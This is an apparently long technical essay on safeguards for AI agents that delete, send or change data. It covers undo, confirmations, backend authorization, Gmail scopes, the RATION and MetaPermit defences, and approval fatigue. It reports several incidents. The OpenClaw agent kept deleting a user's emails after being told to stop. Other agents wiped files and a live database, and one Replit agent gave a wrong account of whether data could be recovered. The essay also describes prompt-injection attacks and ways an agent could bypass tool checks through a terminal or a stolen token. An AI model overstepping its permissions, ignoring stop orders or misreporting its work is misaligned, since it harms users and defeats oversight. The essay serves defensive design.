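Suppose that one deletion in 100 is wrong, an uncorrected mistake loses someone two hours, answering a confirmation prompt takes five seconds and undoing a mistake takes a minute. If people catch half of the mistakes at the prompt but notice 90% of them before the trash empties, asking for confirmation takes an average of about 41 seconds per deletion, including time lost to mistakes, and relying on undo takes about 8. If they notice only 10% in time, relying on undo takes about 65 seconds, so asking is better. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily undo depends on people noticing mistakes in time.

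A person who drags a file to the trash knows which file it was and often notices a mistake immediately, but when an agent deletes a file, the user may not find out until they need it, perhaps long after the trash has emptied. The harness should therefore report each deletion in a message with an undo button. AWS has a middle tier of medium-risk actions that proceed while the operator is notified, but notification can prevent loss only if the action is still reversible when the operator reads the message.

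Watching the agent is no substitute for either control. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Confirmation and undo also work together. In the delete tier, the confirmation lets Priya check the agent's choice of files, and the trash protects her if she misses a mistake. A product could reasonably skip the prompt when an agent trashes a file that only its principal uses, if the trash keeps the file for weeks and the principal gets a notice. Trashing a colleague's file should still require a prompt, because the colleague who would miss the file doesn't get the notice.

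Ou summarizes a study that tested where to put confirmations in a longer task. He reports that asking just before irreversible steps cut completion time by 13.54%, and that 81% of participants preferred it to asking at every step or only at the end. Neither result shows that people caught more harmful mistakes.

### Five ways to make actions easier to undo or check

| Method | What it stores | How long it lasts | Where it fails |
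|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | The item, marked as deleted | Until a set date or until someone empties the trash | The agent purges the item directly or erases its contents |
| Delayed send | The finished message | Usually seconds or minutes | The user notices after the message has gone |
| Snapshot | A copy of the data at one moment | As long as the service keeps it | The data changed after the copy, or the copy disappears with the original |
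| Dry run | A list of what a command would change | Until the data changes | The simulation leaves out an effect |
| Staged batch | Changes that haven't run yet | Until someone applies or discards them | The user applies them without reading |

#### Soft delete

Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, a post from before the PocketOS incident, describes the delayed deletion of a volume:

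1. The server checks that the user may access the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if they have set it up.
2. The server marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
3. It waits. If someone cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume.
4. If nobody cancels, it detaches the volume, destroys the data on disk and cleans up the records.

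If an error interrupts the process, the server also removes the mark, so the data stays in place. But in the published code, the function deletes the volume immediately if the delay setting is off or if the record of the user or the change is missing. Refusing the deletion when either record is missing would be safer. The 48-hour window is also short for a deletion on a Friday afternoon, since it closes before anyone is back at work.

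Soft delete protects only the kind of object it was built for. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asks Railway to look for a disaster backup after a command erased a whole group of tables in a live database. The volume still existed, so an undo for deleted volumes had nothing to restore. An office agent can cause the same problem by deleting all the text in a contract draft, because the file stays in its folder and never reaches the trash.

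#### Delayed send

With delayed sending, the mail program holds a message for a set time before sending it. The user can fully cancel it during that time because nobody else has received it. A person who has just pressed "Send" may notice a wrong name within seconds, but someone whose agent sends mail in the background may not look for an hour. The harness could hold routine messages for ten minutes or more and show the user the queue. A delay that long wouldn't work for urgent messages, such as a note that the user is running late.

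#### Snapshots

A snapshot restores the data as it was at a fixed time. If the service takes one at midnight and an agent wipes the database at three in the afternoon, the snapshot lacks the last 15 hours of work. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously archives the log of changes and can restore the database to any moment the archive covers. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and the backups saved only part of the data.

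Restoring a backup can destroy data. On Railway, a restore removes all newer backups, so an agent that tries to repair a mistake with last week's backup may erase yesterday's. A harness should treat such a restore as a deletion and require confirmation first. Railway reduces the danger by preparing the restored volume as a change for the user to review and by keeping the previous volume.

#### Dry runs

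A dry run lists the items a command would affect without changing them. For "delete every file with 'draft' in its name", it returns the matching files, including any that belong to someone else. Ou uses the term for a weaker check, in which the agent describes what it intends to do and a person approves. An agent that has misunderstood the target will describe the wrong one, so ordinary software should produce the list instead of the agent.

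A dry run can also miss side effects, such as a notice the drive sends to everyone who follows a folder. Ou suggests running actions in an isolated copy of the system and showing the reviewer the real result, though he acknowledges that this can't work for emails, payments and calls to outside services.

#### Staged batches

Railway's dashboard collects changes and shows how they differ from the current setup. The user can discard individual changes, and nothing takes effect until they press "Deploy". A harness can do the same with an agent's deletions, so that Priya reviews one list at the end of the task instead of answering a prompt for each file.

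The harness can also split a large deletion into parts. If a company wants to remove 3,000 old records, the harness could move 20 to the trash, wait a day and then continue. This catches mistakes that people notice quickly, such as a missing price list, but not the loss of a contract that nobody will open until the next audit.

### Where undo stops working

Undo changes records only in systems that the principal or the service controls. It can't remove copies from other people's computers or make people forget what they have read. Even if a mail system could remove the acceptance from Alex's inbox after he had read it, Harlow would still know that Priya was willing to take the new date.

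Disclosing a secret can be partly undone if its owner can replace it, which is possible for a password or key but not for a home address or a medical diagnosis. In October 2026, an attacker inside Railway's systems obtained and decrypted some of the variables that customers store there, affecting at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*). Developers commonly keep passwords and keys in such variables. A customer can replace a stolen key, which makes it useless from then on, but can't retrieve whatever the attacker has already read with it.

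Compensation also needs the principal's decision, because a correction to Alex draws attention to the mistake and a refund to the wrong customer may create a dispute. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. So when a user reports a wrong deletion, the harness should pause the agent's ability to make changes and leave the repair to a person.

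### What a deletion preview should show

A deletion preview has to help the person find any file that doesn't belong on the list. It should begin with the number of items, so that someone who meant to delete five files notices if the pattern matched 300. The preview can show a short list in full, but it has to sample a long one. A random sample works poorly because it can easily miss the mistakes. If 3 of 300 files are still needed, a random sample of 10 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The harness should instead put the suspicious items first, such as files that someone opened this week, files with a different owner and files with no other copy.

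The preview should also show what depends on the items. Another document may link to a draft, and a running service may keep its database on a storage volume. Crane complains that Railway's API gave no warning that the volume was in use.

Information about whether deleted data can be recovered, and until when, has to come from the service. The Replit agent was wrong about whether recovery was possible, and the dashboard in the PocketOS case was misleading too, so the service should check that a copy exists before it lists the data as recoverable. If the check can't confirm this, the preview should warn that the deletion may be permanent.

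#### A confirmation that habit can't complete

For a purge or a very large batch, the person should have to do something that requires reading the preview, such as typing the number of files or the name of the folder. This works better than typing "DELETE", which is the same every time and soon becomes automatic. Requiring such a check to move five files to the trash would be excessive, and people would get used to it as well.

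Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing a name slows down a person, but an agent that has found the volume's identifier can probably supply its name too. An emailed code fails if the agent can read the mailbox, as Priya's can. Approval on a separate device avoids both problems. Crane, Ou and AWS offer no tests of how many wrong deletions such measures prevent.

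#### A second approver

A second person should approve the largest permanent deletions, as in UT Austin's default rule. Ou also mentions having several people approve some high-risk actions. In AWS's approach, the second reviewer only steps in when the first is absent, so a single person may still decide.

Two approvals are useful only if both people check the list, and each may assume that the other has. The harness should therefore show both people the full preview and hide each person's answer from the other until both have decided. It also helps to choose an approver who would suffer from a mistake, such as someone on the team that uses the data. If there is no such person, a delay of a few days before the purge gives the owner a chance to look again.

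### Priya's old drafts

The agent's search finds eight drafts in the shared folder. Five are Priya's, all from March, and three belong to her colleague Ben. She has told the agent to trash her five, so the harness shows her this preview.

| Field | What the preview shows | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Move 5 files to the trash" | She can see that this isn't a purge |
| Files | All five names and dates, each with a link | The list is short enough to read |
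| Owner | "All 5 are yours. 3 drafts by Ben are not included." | She knows what will stay in the folder |
| In use | "Ben opened draft 4 yesterday" | He may still need it |
| Other copies | "Draft 2 has no copy elsewhere" | A later purge would destroy it |
| Recovery | The date when the drive will empty the trash | She knows how long she has to change her mind |
| Buttons | "Move 5 files to the trash", "Choose files", "Keep all" | She can remove draft 4 without starting again |

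Priya unticks draft 4 and asks Ben about it. The harness freezes the new list of four files and moves them to the trash, and the agent tells her where she can restore them from. The agent doesn't empty the trash, because she didn't ask it to and the drive will eventually do so automatically.

If Priya then writes "Ben's too", she is asking directly, but the files aren't hers. Even if the drive would allow the deletion, the harness should send Ben the list of his three drafts and leave them in the folder until he approves, even if that means waiting for him to return from holiday. He may have kept one because it contains the only record of a clause that Harlow later withdrew, and Priya couldn't have known that from the file's name or date.

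## Enforcing authorization in the backend

Priya's and Ben's drafts are safe only if software blocks the delete call until someone approves it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, relied instead on a written instruction to the model. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (the compression of earlier turns), and the agent lost her instruction.

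The agent then began clearing the inbox with terminal commands. In a comment on one of them, it described a "nuclear option" for everything from before 15 February that it hadn't decided to keep. Yue sent four messages from her phone between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She ran to the computer and killed every process on it. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, as it later admitted in an exchange quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

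Compaction can explain why the agent started without permission, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one and hadn't worked out the full cause. The agent later claimed to remember her instruction, but she had just repeated it in her question, so the claim is weak evidence against her explanation.

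Afterwards, the agent wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file, requiring it to show a plan and get approval first. This rule has the same weakness as the instruction it lost, because both are text that the model may drop or disregard. If the harness had refused every trash call without a recorded approval, the agent would still have lost Yue's instruction, but she would have received a prompt instead of losing her emails. Stopping an agent also requires software, because a message that says "stop" is more text for the model to interpret. A stop button in the harness blocks further tool calls, and if the user revokes the agent's token, the mail service will also refuse its commands.

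### The path of a tool call

A harness that enforces rules itself handles each call in seven steps.

1. It receives the call, fills in any defaults and works out the exact action.
2. It identifies the user and the agent from the login session.
3. It checks whether the agent's credential covers this kind of action.
4. It applies a policy, a set of rules stored outside the model, to the tool, the arguments and the context.
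5. It allows the call, denies it or holds it for approval.
6. The service makes its own check before carrying out the action.
7. The harness logs the call, the decision and the result, and it logs refused calls too.

The harness can check only the calls that pass through it. Surapani and colleagues apply the old security principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access when it happens instead of relying on a broad approval at the start. Yue's agent ran its email commands in a terminal, so a check on a dedicated email tool would have missed them. Developers can prevent this bypass by keeping the mail credential outside the environment where the agent runs commands.

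A service needs to identify the agent as well as the user if it is to give them different permissions. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge et al., 2026) describes a web platform for scientific computing where agents run under the user's own identity. The platform creates a new token for the user at the start of each session, and every job the agent submits carries that user's identity. The facility can therefore trace each job to a person, and the agent can't exceed that person's rights. But the software that schedules the jobs receives the same token from the user and the agent, so it has no basis for refusing the agent something it allows the user. In an office, Priya may want to be able to purge files without giving her agent the same power. If the agent has a separate identity linked to hers, the service can give it fewer permissions.

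Surapani and colleagues recommend basing the policy decision on records of both who delegated what to whom and where the content behind the call came from.

The service's check doesn't depend on the permissions a caller lists. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes."*, a developer reports that Gmail refused to send an email even though the token file on their computer listed the broadest permission. Google had presumably issued the token with narrower permissions, which editing the file would not have changed.

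In pseudocode, the harness's part looks like this:

```
handle(call, session):
    user, agent = session.user, session.agent     # from the login, not the model
    action = resolve(call.tool, call.arguments)   # drop unknown fields, add defaults

    if not covers(agent.credential, action):
        decision = DENY
    else:
        decision = policy(user, agent, action, session.facts)

    if decision == ASK:
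        if approvals.use_once(user, digest(action)):
            decision = ALLOW
        else:
            show_preview(user, action)
            decision = HOLD

    log(user, agent, action, decision)
    if decision == ALLOW:
        log(service.run(action, agent.credential))   # the service checks again
```

The agent can add "user_approved: true" to its call or write that Priya said yes yesterday, but neither has any effect. The "resolve" step drops fields the tool doesn't define, and no later code uses the agent's prose. An approval counts only if it is in the approvals store, and only the confirmation screen can write there. When Priya approves, the harness runs the function again with the same action. The session facts must be things the harness recorded itself, such as which outside pages the agent has opened. If a developer included the agent's own summary among them, the agent's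 claims could influence the policy.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains two built-in ways to hold a function call in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building agents. With user confirmation, Bedrock pauses before running a function and sends its name and input values to the developer's application, which asks the user for a yes or no. With return of control, Bedrock hands the call back to the application, which can ask the user, validate the values, change them or refuse. Developers turn on return of control for a whole group of actions, so if "search files" and "delete files" share a group, every search goes back to the application too. In both cases, the developer has to build the confirmation screen and handle timeouts.

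AWS also says fixed logic should decide how risky a call is. If a model makes that decision after reading the same untrusted content as the agent, planted text could cause it to rate a dangerous call as harmless. AWS accepts a model's rating only as an additional input that fixed rules then check. Its baseline lets reads proceed but requires one reviewer even for low-risk writes. That would be too strict for an office assistant because every unsent draft would need approval.

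### What Gmail's permissions can separate

Many services limit an application's access with OAuth, a standard that lets users grant access without sharing their password. The user approves one or more scopes, each a named set of permissions, and the service issues a token limited to those scopes. Of the scopes Google lists for Gmail, five matter most for an email agent.

| Scope | Read mail | Write drafts | Send | Move mail to the trash | Permanently delete mail |
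|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | No | Drafts only |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not messages or threads |
| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists three scopes that allow an application to create an email draft, and all three also allow it to send email. If a harness blocks only the ordinary send operation, the agent can still save a message as a draft and then send the draft. Google's *Method* page for sending drafts confirms that the gmail.compose scope is sufficient.

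Google's risk labels don't match the tiers either. Google calls gmail.send "sensitive" but puts gmail.readonly in the "restricted" class, which requires a stricter review. This order makes sense if the main concern is how much of a user's data an application can see. For an agent that already works for the user, sending is usually more dangerous than reading.

A scope for composing email can also let an agent delete drafts permanently. According to Google's description, as reproduced in Apidog's *Gmail API*, the delete operation removes a draft immediately and permanently without moving it to the trash. Arcade, which makes tools for agents, lists gmail.compose as the scope for its delete-draft tool and gmail.modify for its tool that trashes messages. If "old drafts" had meant unsent emails in Priya's mailbox, an agent with only gmail.compose could have permanently deleted them, even though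 it couldn't have trashed a newsletter.

According to EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, the broadest scope, mail.google.com, also enables access through IMAP and SMTP, the older protocols that mail programs use. A harness that monitors only Gmail API calls would miss anything the agent did through those protocols.

Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed only the gmail.readonly scope. If its token had been limited to that scope, Gmail would have refused every trash command, regardless of what the agent had forgotten. Once Yue had approved a list, the harness could have used a second token with gmail.modify to trash only the messages on it.

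No scope limits the arguments of a call, though, so none can stop an email to the wrong Alex.

### How a harness supplies the missing distinction

Google's Gmail MCP server works around the lack of a drafts-only scope by limiting the tools it offers agents. According to Google's setup guide, the server uses the gmail.readonly and gmail.compose scopes, so its token permits sending email. But its nine tools search and read threads, create and list drafts, and manage labels. None of them sends, trashes or deletes anything. After the agent writes a draft, the user opens it in Gmail, checks it and sends it.

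This separation holds only as long as the agent can't get the token. If the token is in a file on the user's computer and the agent has a terminal, it can bypass the server and call Gmail directly. A limit in the token's scope still applies in that case. The email connector from Veryfront, for example, uses gmail.modify and offers no tool for permanently deleting messages. Even if an agent stole its token, Gmail would reject a request to permanently delete a message. Developers should therefore rely on the scope wherever it can block the actions they want to prevent, and on the choice of tools only where it can't.

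An agent that sends email after approval needs a slightly different arrangement. A small program, separate from the agent, holds the token and offers two tools, one to save a draft and one to request that it be sent. When the agent asks to send a draft, the program locks the message against changes, shows it to Priya and sends it if she approves.

The program should send the frozen copy that Priya approved. If it told Gmail to send the stored draft instead, Gmail would include any edits the agent had made since her approval.

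The same program can enforce limits that Gmail doesn't offer, such as allowing mail only to company addresses or requiring a new approval to trash more than 20 messages an hour. The hourly limit would have left most of Yue's emails in place even if every other safeguard had failed.

### Controls on admin operations

An admin operation can change what later checks allow, so a confirmation isn't enough. Five additional controls help.

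The first is a separate credential for admin operations, which the agent's everyday token shouldn't permit. Google enforces this separation for one of Gmail's most sensitive settings, which controls who else can manage a user's mail. The scope for that setting, gmail.settings.sharing, is available only to Google's business customers, through a software account with authority across the whole organisation. An ordinary user can't grant it to an agent, even by mistake. Because this credential can reach many people's mailboxes, it should stay inside a program that only makes approved changes. Google is less strict about gmail.settings.basic, which covers mail filters, but creating a filter also belongs in the admin tier because filters act on messages that haven't arrived yet.

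Elevation should also be brief. After approval, the harness obtains a credential for that one change, and the credential expires within minutes. Nobody can then find it in an old file and reuse it, as the agent did in the April 2026 database deletion. The credential also has to be limited to one operation on one resource, because an agent can do damage before it expires. That deletion took only seconds.

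Fresh authentication means the user proves their identity again just before the change. Priya's browser may stay logged in all day, and her agent may be operating it, so an open session doesn't show that she is present. A fingerprint or a physical security key does show this, but a password is weaker evidence if the browser fills it in automatically.

For the most serious changes, one person should request the action and another should approve it. Microsoft builds this into Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and can repair faults in cloud systems. The agent has three user roles.

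| Role | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | View conversations, logs and incidents | Chat with the agent, request actions or change anything |
| Standard User | Chat, run diagnostics, request actions | Approve actions, delete resources or modify connectors |
| Administrator | Approve actions, manage connectors, delete resources | No restrictions listed |

In Microsoft's example, an engineer with the Standard User role asks the agent to fix a configuration problem. The agent drafts a plan but can't carry it out until a manager with the Administrator role approves it. The interface sometimes shows buttons a person isn't authorized to use, but the backend rejects the action with an error.

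The roles don't guarantee that a second person reviews each request. An administrator can both request and approve actions, and Microsoft describes no rule against approving one's own request. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator, so in a small team the same person may often do both. Stopping the agent also requires the Administrator role. An engineer without that role who sees the agent doing damage would have to find an administrator first, which could delay the stop. Anyone who can give an agent work should be able to stop it, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm.

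An agent should never change its own permissions, even if its principal tells it to. An agent that can't edit its permission settings directly could still edit the harness's configuration file, create and use a new key, add its account to a group, install another tool server or start a sub-agent with wider access. The policy therefore has to be stored somewhere the agent's account can't write. Yue's agent could add a rule to its own memory file, and presumably it could also have removed one.

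A harness can safely let an agent drop a permission it no longer needs, provided that only a person can restore it. For example, Progent, a research system summarized in *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), can tighten an agent's policy during a task but needs the user's approval to loosen it.

### Sharing the Harlow folder

Suppose Priya now writes, "Let Alex Chen comment on the Harlow folder." She has named the person, the resource and the level of access, which is what the admin tier requires. The agent looks up Chen's address and calls the drive's sharing function, but leaves the access level at the tool's default, "editor". The harness compares that level with her message and refuses the call. The agent tries again with "commenter".

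The company's policy requires more than Priya's approval, because Chen works for another company and the folder contains three of Ben's drafts. The harness shows Priya and Ben the same preview. It lists every file Chen could open, warns that Chen would also see files added later, and offers to share only the contract. Ben notices that one of his drafts contains a comment about the latest date the company could accept, so they decide to share only the contract.

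This is a new action, so it needs a new preview and new approvals. Priya confirms it with her fingerprint on her phone. The harness then obtains a credential that expires after five minutes and can change the sharing settings of only that file. The drive checks that Priya has the right to share the contract, makes the change and returns a confirmation, which the harness logs with both approvals.

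Chen keeps access after the five-minute credential expires, so the harness should prompt for an end date in the preview. Without one, Chen could still be reading new versions of the contract long after the negotiation has ended.

### Policies computed for each task

Fixed rules can require approval for every email to an outsider, but they can't take the user's task into account. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While checking her transactions, the agent reads a note that Eve planted, with instructions to send her $1,500 instead. Both transfers use the same tool and amount, so a fixed rule can't distinguish them unless someone has listed every legitimate payee in advance. Several research systems try to solve this by working out a policy from the user's request.

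#### RATION

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Perplexity and at Purdue and Rutgers universities, gives each task a risk budget. The researchers argue that checking each call separately misses harm that builds up over several calls. For example, an agent may have permission for each restart of a service but restart it so often that nobody can use it.

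Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit constraints. These can fix a value (send only to this address), limit one action (at most $200 per transfer) or limit a total (at most three emails). The model also assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks. RATION uses the records of those tasks to derive a list of allowed tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that write or execute something, and the amount of text processed. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of past harmless runs.

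Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that break an explicit constraint or use a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then multiplies the threshold by 1.5.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four sets of tasks containing prompt injection attacks. Each cell below shows the rate without a defence, followed by the rate with RATION.

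| Test set | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION kept the agent useful, unlike most of the other defences. A defence that filters the available tools allowed fewer attacks to succeed on DTap (11.2%), but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack. DTap is the hardest of the four sets, with attacks generated by another AI agent across 14 fields, and about one in six of them still succeeded against RATION.

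Most of the protection came from the user's explicit constraints. On AgentDyn, these alone cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. But the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds prevented no further attacks.

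The thresholds are also weak because they rise by 50% with each warning, so a threshold that started at T reaches T × 1.5ᵏ after k warnings. An agent with a limit of 10 write calls could make 384 after ignoring nine warnings. Each warning is only text for the model to consider, as Yue's instruction was. Du and colleagues suggest that products could ask the user instead when one is present, which would turn the warning into a real control.

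Attackers who adapted their text to RATION raised their success rate in the telecom tasks from 6.4% to 12.0% with one automated method and to 15.7% with another. Most of the successful attacks worked by altering tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%.

The thresholds also depend on the quality of the records used to set them. Du and colleagues used records of harmless tasks from the same test sets. A company would have to use its own logs, and if its agents have routinely copied too many people on emails, RATION will treat that as normal.

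#### MetaPermit

MetaPermit uses a language model to describe each call, then applies fixed rules to decide on it. The model answers five questions about the call, choosing each answer from a short list of values.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action or only a conversation? | Action, conversation |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
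| Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, no |
| Does the user's request justify the arguments? | Yes, no |

Software checks the answers against an ordered list of rules and applies the first rule that matches. It denies any call that matches none. In Alice's case, the model should find that a payment serves her goal but that her request doesn't justify Eve as the recipient. Under the matching rule, the software blocks the transfer and returns the reason to the agent, which can then pay Bob. The model answers the first two questions from the user's request alone, so text planted in an email can't affect those answers.

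Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with 7,545 attack cases for each of their two main models. MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 26.49% to zero with Qwen3-235B and from 2.85% to 0.08% with MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers found that in all six remaining cases, the model had only mentioned the attacker's text in its reasoning before rejecting it. They also gave MetaPermit 95 malicious calls directly, along with text written to make the model choose favourable answers. The text changed the risk rating in 16.8% of calls, but MetaPermit blocked every call.

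MetaPermit reduced task completion much more than RATION did. Under attack, Qwen completed 62.37% of its tasks without a defence and 50.13% with MetaPermit. Nearly all of the drop came from AgentDyn, whose tasks are open-ended and sometimes require the agent to follow useful instructions from third parties. Completion fell from 45.11% to 9.33% in AgentDyn's shopping tasks and from 69.11% to 19.22% in its software tasks.

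The decisions also varied between runs. Ma and colleagues repeated 50 queries 20 times each, with identical inputs. MetaPermit gave the same decision every time for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for a model that decided directly, which is the basis for their claim that MetaPermit is 31% more consistent. The model's five answers were identical in all 20 runs for only 6% of queries, so the fixed rules removed some of the variation, but far from all.

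Inconsistent decisions are a particular problem when an agent can retry a denied call. On average, 90% of a query's runs agreed with its most common decision. If MetaPermit normally denies a harmful call but allows it one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries three times has about a 27% chance of getting the call allowed (1 − 0.9³). The harness can prevent this by storing each refusal and applying it to any identical call in the same task.

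#### How far the results carry over

The success rates of RATION and MetaPermit aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and attacks. Both teams also tested CaMeL, an earlier defence that plans a task before the agent reads any outside content. On AgentDyn, both found that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but lets the agent complete almost none of the tasks.

A defense that works well on one test set can do much worse on another. Ma and colleagues report that Progent's developers found it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Du and colleagues ran it on DTap, the rate fell only from 38.7% to 31.1%.

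Nearly all of these tests involve an attacker, unlike Yue's incident. Du and colleagues did run a small test of agents that overstep after an ordinary error. In one scenario, a web page the user had named was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe, such as probing addresses nobody had asked it to visit, in 83.3% of runs. With RATION, it never did. This is encouraging, but the published percentages are consistent with as few as 12 runs.

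### Fixed rules and inferred rules

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same call every time. A company can test it before use, explain it to an auditor and work out afterwards why it allowed an action. But it treats very different situations alike. For example, Priya has to confirm a two-line reply to an outsider just as she would a message accepting a contract date.

Inferred rules can use the details of a user's request, but they are again subject to the model's errors. If she writes "tell Alex we accept the new date", MetaPermit should rate her goal as ambiguous and the action as high-risk, and therefore block the email until she clarifies what she means. On another run, the model might rate the same request as clear. RATION would have a different problem, because it extracts the permitted recipient before the agent has opened her contacts and found two people called Alex.

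The harness can combine the two by letting inferred rules add restrictions but never remove them. The tier then sets the minimum control for every send, delete and admin call, and the inferred policy can block a call or require an approval that the tier doesn't. If the model infers a wrong rule, the worst result is an unnecessary refusal. MetaPermit's shopping results show that unnecessary refusals can be frequent enough to make an agent useless, so developers need to measure them on their own tasks before turning on such a policy.

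The explicit constraints are the most promising part for office work because the user can check them. Before the agent starts, the harness could show Priya the limits it has extracted, such as "one email, to Alex Chen" and "no deletions". She can correct a short list of limits more easily than judge 30 tool calls later. Once she accepts the limits, the harness stores them outside the model's context, where compaction can't remove them.

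It also has to let Yue change them. She told her agent to wait "until I tell you to", so she expected to give permission later in the same conversation. RATION sets its policy before the task begins, and MetaPermit checks each call against the original request. An office product built on either system would need a way to recognize her later approval and extend the agent's delete permission only to the emails she had approved.

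## Approval fatigue, standing permission and automated review

Software outside the model can hold every email and deletion until Priya approves it. That protects her only if she notices when an action is wrong, and people who answer many approval prompts pay less attention to each one. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Products reduce the number of prompts through standing permission, which lets a person approve a class of actions in advance, or through automated review, in which an automated reviewer decides on individual actions in the person's place.

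### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared people's approval decisions with those of the automated reviewer in Claude Code, its coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The automated reviewer judged the same commands.

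The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the reviewer stopped and how many only the testers stopped. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
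| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking a person as well as the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People refused about 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed may also have been harder for people to catch.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. Testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would make the effect of repeated prompts look larger than it is.

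The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify turning the reviewer on by default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But people who know they are being watched usually take more care, and these testers still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The study also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the automated reviewer's rate of false blocks has to come from other tests.

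In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two rates measure somewhat different things, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. But they show that people who approve nearly every command will still reject a proposal when they have something substantial to judge.

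A plan appears once, before the work starts, and describes the work in ordinary language, so it's a good place for Priya to correct a misunderstanding about which contract she means. She still has to confirm her email separately because the plan usually won't contain the final text.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt is worth showing if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. As in the comparison of prompts with undo, p is the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it runs anyway and c the cost of asking. If d is the chance that the person notices the mistake, the prompt pays when

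p × d × L > c

The left side is the most a prompt can cost and still be worth showing. The table applies Anthropic's two detection rates to an action that would lose $2,000 if it went wrong. It also includes a trivial action, such as renaming a private file, where a mistake wastes a dollar's worth of time.

| Action | p | d | L | Value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, at the average detection rate | 1% | 13.6% | $2,000 | $2.72 |
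| Risky, after 50 or more prompts | 1% | 5% | $2,000 | $1.00 |
| Trivial | 1% | 13.6% | $1 | About a seventh of a cent |

If the person's time is worth $60 an hour, a five-second prompt costs about 8 cents, so it is worthwhile for the risky action both at the average detection rate and after 50 prompts. If the prompt interrupts other work and the person needs two minutes to resume it, the prompt costs about $2 and is worthwhile only at the average detection rate. The prompt for the trivial action is never worthwhile, because it would save only one cent even if the person noticed every mistake.

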